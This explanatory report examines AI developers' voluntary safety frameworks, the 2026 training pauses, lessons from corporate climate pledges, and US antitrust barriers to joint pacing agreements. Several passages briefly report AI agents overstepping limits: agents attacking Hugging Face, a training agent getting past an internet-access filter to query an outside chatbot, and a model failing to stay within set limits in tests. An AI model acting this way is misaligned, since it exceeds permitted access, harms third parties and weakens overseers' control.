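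Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by late 2025. Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best parts of every framework would have scored only 52 percent. The criteria reflect the researchers' view of good practice, and a new industry was likely to score badly against standards drawn from older ones.

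Jennifer Wang and colleagues found a similar spread when they graded companies on earlier pledges, made to the White House starting in July 2023. OpenAI scored 83 percent, but the average for the 16 companies was a little over half. Eleven of them scored zero for protecting their models' weights from theft. The researchers could grade only what companies had disclosed, so a careful but secretive company would have scored poorly.

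Outsiders also find it hard to prove that a company has broken such a promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which include being open about how it applies them. Google said it was keeping the commitments. They set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so neither side could prove its case from the text.

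OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how a company can cross its own threshold and still release a model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI could fairly say that good enough safeguards make a dangerous ability tolerable, but it also judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough.

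In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended frameworks that were vague and unfinished, comparing them to an early version of a product that a company can test and improve. A mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop, so he thought critics should pay less attention to gaps in the frameworks and more to how often companies revised them. This is a reasonable way to learn, but a company that can revise its promises whenever it likes can also remove one that has become too expensive.

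### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, went further than anything in the Seoul text. The company pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

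Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company had concluded that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. He saw little sense in promising to stop alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". If Anthropic had stopped, its customers could have gone to OpenAI, and Anthropic, which worries more than most companies about safety, would have had less influence over the technology.

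That argument could have been made just as easily in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change openly and in advance. But he argues that people had relied on the pledge, and that breaking it made future coordination harder, both among the laboratories and between them and governments. A rival deciding whether to slow down alongside Anthropic would now have good reason to want more assurance than a promise from the company.

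### The pauses of 2026

The companies paused some of their work later that year. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. It announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks.

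OpenAI stopped more work in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools. Days later the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests.

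Then, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants to protect the model's weights better and improve its behaviour, and will wait longer if the company is not ready by January. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve its successors.

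A six-week delay is a significant sacrifice in this industry. Finke estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by seven months, so six weeks is about a fifth of that lead, and the gap between Anthropic and its American rivals is smaller. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Most of the earlier pauses are weaker evidence of restraint, because they followed accidents the companies badly needed to stop. An AI agent that breaks into other people's computers brings lawsuits and frightens customers, so a purely selfish company might have paused too. The November delay is stronger evidence, because Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused it. No policy required it either, since Anthropic had removed the relevant pledge nine months before.

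Employees may also have had some influence. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry saw the summer's pauses as a direct result. It also describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the more careful, while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers.

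Neither company stopped selling new models for long. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it delayed their successor. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that shares in the newly listed company rose 5 percent on the day of the announcement. But one day's trading after a volatile first week is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year's delay.

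### What happened to corporate climate pledges

Companies have been making public promises about their emissions for much longer, so there is better evidence on whether they keep them. In a 2025 study in Nature Climate Change, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020. About 61 percent met their targets, 9 percent reported that they had missed them, and the other 31 percent stopped mentioning them. The press covered only three of the 88 failures, although companies had received more favorable coverage when they announced the targets.

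Most of these companies kept their word, but a company usually chooses a target it expects to meet. Companies have met expensive targets less often. In 2020 BP promised to cut its oil and gas production by 40 percent by 2030. It reduced the cut to 25 percent in 2023, after energy prices soared, and in 2025 it abandoned the cut and planned to produce more. BP's shares had fallen behind those of rivals that had never promised to cut production.

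Joint promises proved fragile too. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks, which promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. It grew to more than 140 banks with about $74 trillion in assets. Republican politicians accused it of boycotting fossil fuels, and the six largest American banks left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office. The remaining members loosened the rules in April 2025 to keep the group together. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left anyway, and in October 2025 the members voted to close it as a membership body.

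Outside checks helped somewhat. The Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets, gives them two years to turn a general promise into a detailed plan. In March 2024 it marked 239 companies, including Microsoft and Walmart, as having missed that deadline for at least one commitment. It could not force them to cut emissions, but it did make their failures public.

The most important difference seems to be how a promise would affect the company's main product. Shell made good progress on reducing emissions from its own operations, but fought in court against a limit on emissions from the fuel it sells. Publishing a safety framework is about as much trouble for an AI developer as cleaner operations were for Shell, and most large developers have published one. A promise to stop training is more like BP's promise to produce less oil. Anthropic withdrew its version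 of such a promise after two and a half years, before it ever had to keep it.

### Amodei's plan for joint limits

In the follow-up to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His original essay of 12 September proposed three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic could adopt by itself. The second was coordination among developers in democratic countries, and the third was bringing in China.

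According to Holland & Knight, companies could coordinate through capability checkpoints. For example, if a model broke into test computers without human help in more than an agreed share of attempts, its developer would have to pass certain safety tests before training it further or releasing it. Companies could also limit what goes into a model, such as the amount of computing power, the type of training run, or how much they use AI systems to improve AI.

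These commitments would make up a pacing agreement, under which competing developers slow their work on capabilities until safety work catches up. The case for one is that companies face a collective action problem, since they might all prefer to slow down together but each would lose customers by slowing down alone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter asking all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

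This time, rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed some version of the idea, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The governments were less receptive. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese officials and state media treated the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

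A company also gives up less by endorsing a limit on everyone than by accepting one alone. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argues that letting evaluators in is a believable commitment because Anthropic gives up money, confidentiality and freedom, whereas the other two steps would restrict its competitors as well. Joint limits may still be a good idea, since a limit on one company would achieve little, but an executive's support for them is weak evidence of how much he would give up.

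Companies would also have to check on each other. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering users' questions. In *ModelTalk*, on the podcast ChinaTalk, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can even measure the AI frontier whose pace companies are supposed to control.

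These objections are strongest against a limit on how fast models improve. Computing power is easier to check, at least with access to a company's records, and two American companies could give the same auditor that access far more easily than the United States and China could. But an auditor would still struggle to tell how much of a research idea came from a model and how much from a person.

The same newspaper describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between two players. In one version, the leader pauses and the follower uses the time to catch up. This stops when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when chips become harder for it to get. If that is right, a third developer outside a pacing agreement would be more likely to join after seeing evidence of danger than after losing access to some supplies, so companies that find something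 alarming in their own models should probably tell their rivals.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree

Governments can limit almost anything by treaty without facing an antitrust case, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to scrap missiles. But two companies that agree to make less of something could be accused of conspiring against their customers.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But a few types, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

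A pacing agreement could look much like a limit on output. Even if a court applied the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to argue that their agreement made the world safer. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and that judges should not hear arguments that it is bad in a particular industry.

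Competition regulators have good reason to be suspicious of technical cooperation, because companies have used it to avoid making products cleaner. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The carmakers had been holding legitimate meetings to discuss the technology. The case also shows that an American exemption would not be enough for companies that sell in Europe, where the Commission enforces its own competition law.

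### Two laboratories and one cap

Suppose two leading laboratories sign a contract that bars each of them, for a year, from training any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. They exchange computing records every month, and whoever breaks the limit must pay the other a large sum. A business customer then sues on behalf of everyone who bought access to their models. It argues that without the limit, a better model would have come out and prices would have fallen.

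If the court treats the cap as illegal per se, the laboratories cannot defend it by describing the danger. The customers still have to prove their losses. If they prove $400 million, the law triples it:

*damages = 3 × $400 million = $1.2 billion*

Either laboratory might have to pay the whole sum. Meanwhile a third laboratory, which signed nothing, can go on training above the cap.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that an agreement between AI companies to pause needs firm commitments, monitoring and penalties for cheating to work, but these terms would also be evidence in an antitrust suit that competitors had an agreement. A vaguer deal would be safer in court but easier to break.

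Now suppose that Congress sets the same cap. The laboratories obey because they have to, and obeying a law is not a conspiracy. They could even have lobbied for it together, since the courts protect joint requests to the government. Felstead goes through several designs from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a safety test triggers a pause. The designs compare like this:

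| How the cap comes about | Antitrust risk | Can a rival train above the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory decides alone | Low, because they have no agreement | Yes, and either laboratory can change its mind |
| The two laboratories sign a contract | High | Yes |
| Each signs separately with one auditor, whose findings can pause both | Lower, but uncertain | Yes, unless it signs too |
| Congress sets the cap | None for obeying it | Only by breaking the law or training beyond its reach |

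The Sherman Act also carries criminal penalties, including up to ten years in prison for individuals. Prosecutors normally save these for secret price-fixing and similar schemes, so a public agreement about safety would be much more likely to lead to a civil case than a criminal one.

### The protection that already exists

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies some protection from antitrust liability. Congress passed the original version in 1984 because it feared that antitrust law was discouraging joint research. A court must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the companies have notified the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses ($400 million in the example) rather than three times that amount.

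Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks the act would probably cover laboratories that designed safety tests together or compared technical results. It probably would not cover the cap. The act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, and most agreements that stop them from doing other research of their own. He suggests that Congress add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, end after a fixed time and allow outside review.

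Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. In July 2020 it told Eli Lilly and five other drug companies that it would not challenge their plan to share information about factories that could make COVID-19 antibody treatments. But that plan was meant to increase production, and a pacing agreement would do the opposite. Even if the department's response is favourable, customers and state attorneys general can still sue.

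The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Most of this law lapses unless Congress renews it, but section 708, on voluntary agreements, is permanent. It lets the president bring competitors together to meet a threat to national defence. The act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the approved agreement then have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims.

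In 2020 the US government used section 708 of the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Nobody appears to have used it to slow an industry down, and a judge might doubt that a law about production can be used to limit it. Attacks by AI agents on power grids or hospitals would make the strongest case for using it to slow AI. But a president has to start the process, and Trump has shown little interest in a slowdown.

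### "Moat-digging" or a real obstacle?

Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support, perhaps including antitrust waivers. He asked for a "narrow waiver" to cover "certain kinds of safety conversations". The companies' later requests seem to have been wider. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

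FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq. He meant that the leading companies might be using safety to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, and offered to meet with any laboratory that had a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who did the same job under President Biden, said companies need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law does not forbid it.

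The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the accusation more fully. It argues that the leading developers spend heavily on training because each is afraid of falling behind. If they all agreed to slow down, they could spend less and reduce their losses while keeping their positions. New rules would also burden smaller companies most. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

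Amodei has responded to the charge of keeping start-ups out. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or exempt less capable models. This is a good reply, but it does not address the savings that the largest companies would share among themselves. They could address that concern by promising to spend the savings on safety research and letting an auditor check.

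The companies also have good reason to want certainty. A laboratory's lawyer has to consider years of litigation and triple damages, even if the laboratory would probably win. State attorneys general don't have to follow the Justice Department's lead. In 2023 the insurer Munich Re left a net-zero alliance of insurers, citing antitrust risk. Several others left within weeks of a warning letter from 23 state attorneys general, and the alliance later closed.

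A good cause does not always protect companies from federal antitrust scrutiny. In 2019, four carmakers agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the first Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, which it dropped five months later. An AI company that has already fallen out with the government, as Anthropic has, might reasonably want more assurance than an offer of a meeting.

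Some of this disagreement arises because people use "safety" to mean different activities. Most of the officials and lawyers accept that companies can warn each other about a flaw or test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says existing routes give companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Agreeing to train smaller models or release them later is legally much riskier, and the officials who say no exemption is necessary have not said such an agreement would be legal.

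The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Almost all opposed a special exemption written by Congress, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the 1978 engineers' case might prevent the agencies from trading any competition for safety. If so, guidance could help companies share information but could not make a cap on training lawful.

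### Guidance and legislation so far

Companies no longer even have general guidance on cooperating with competitors. In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines describing some arrangements they would normally not challenge, but they withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) describes the agencies' February 2026 request for ideas on a replacement. Several replies asked for protection for AI safety work.

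By September the Justice Department was considering guidance specifically on AI safety. One model is the two agencies' 2014 statement reassuring companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq notes that a similar statement would not necessarily settle whether companies could coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Neither agency appears to have published anything final.

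Congress has not passed an exemption either. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which Felstead supports. It would let companies exchange "information or assistance" to prevent or reduce a frontier model's risks. The act would clearly protect a warning about a dangerous model, but a court might not count a promise to train smaller models as assistance.

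Amodei now puts more weight on ordinary regulation, which would avoid the problem. In his November essay, he asks Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait and stop training or deployment that failed to meet safety standards. Anthropic's trial wait is 14 days, less than a quarter as long, which suggests the company thinks it could wait much longer if its competitors had to do the same. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed the rules, whereas Ball would give them more protection.

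The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of such a law. Trump could still veto it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out. Anthropic's delay is also due to end in January, unless the company decides it needs more time.
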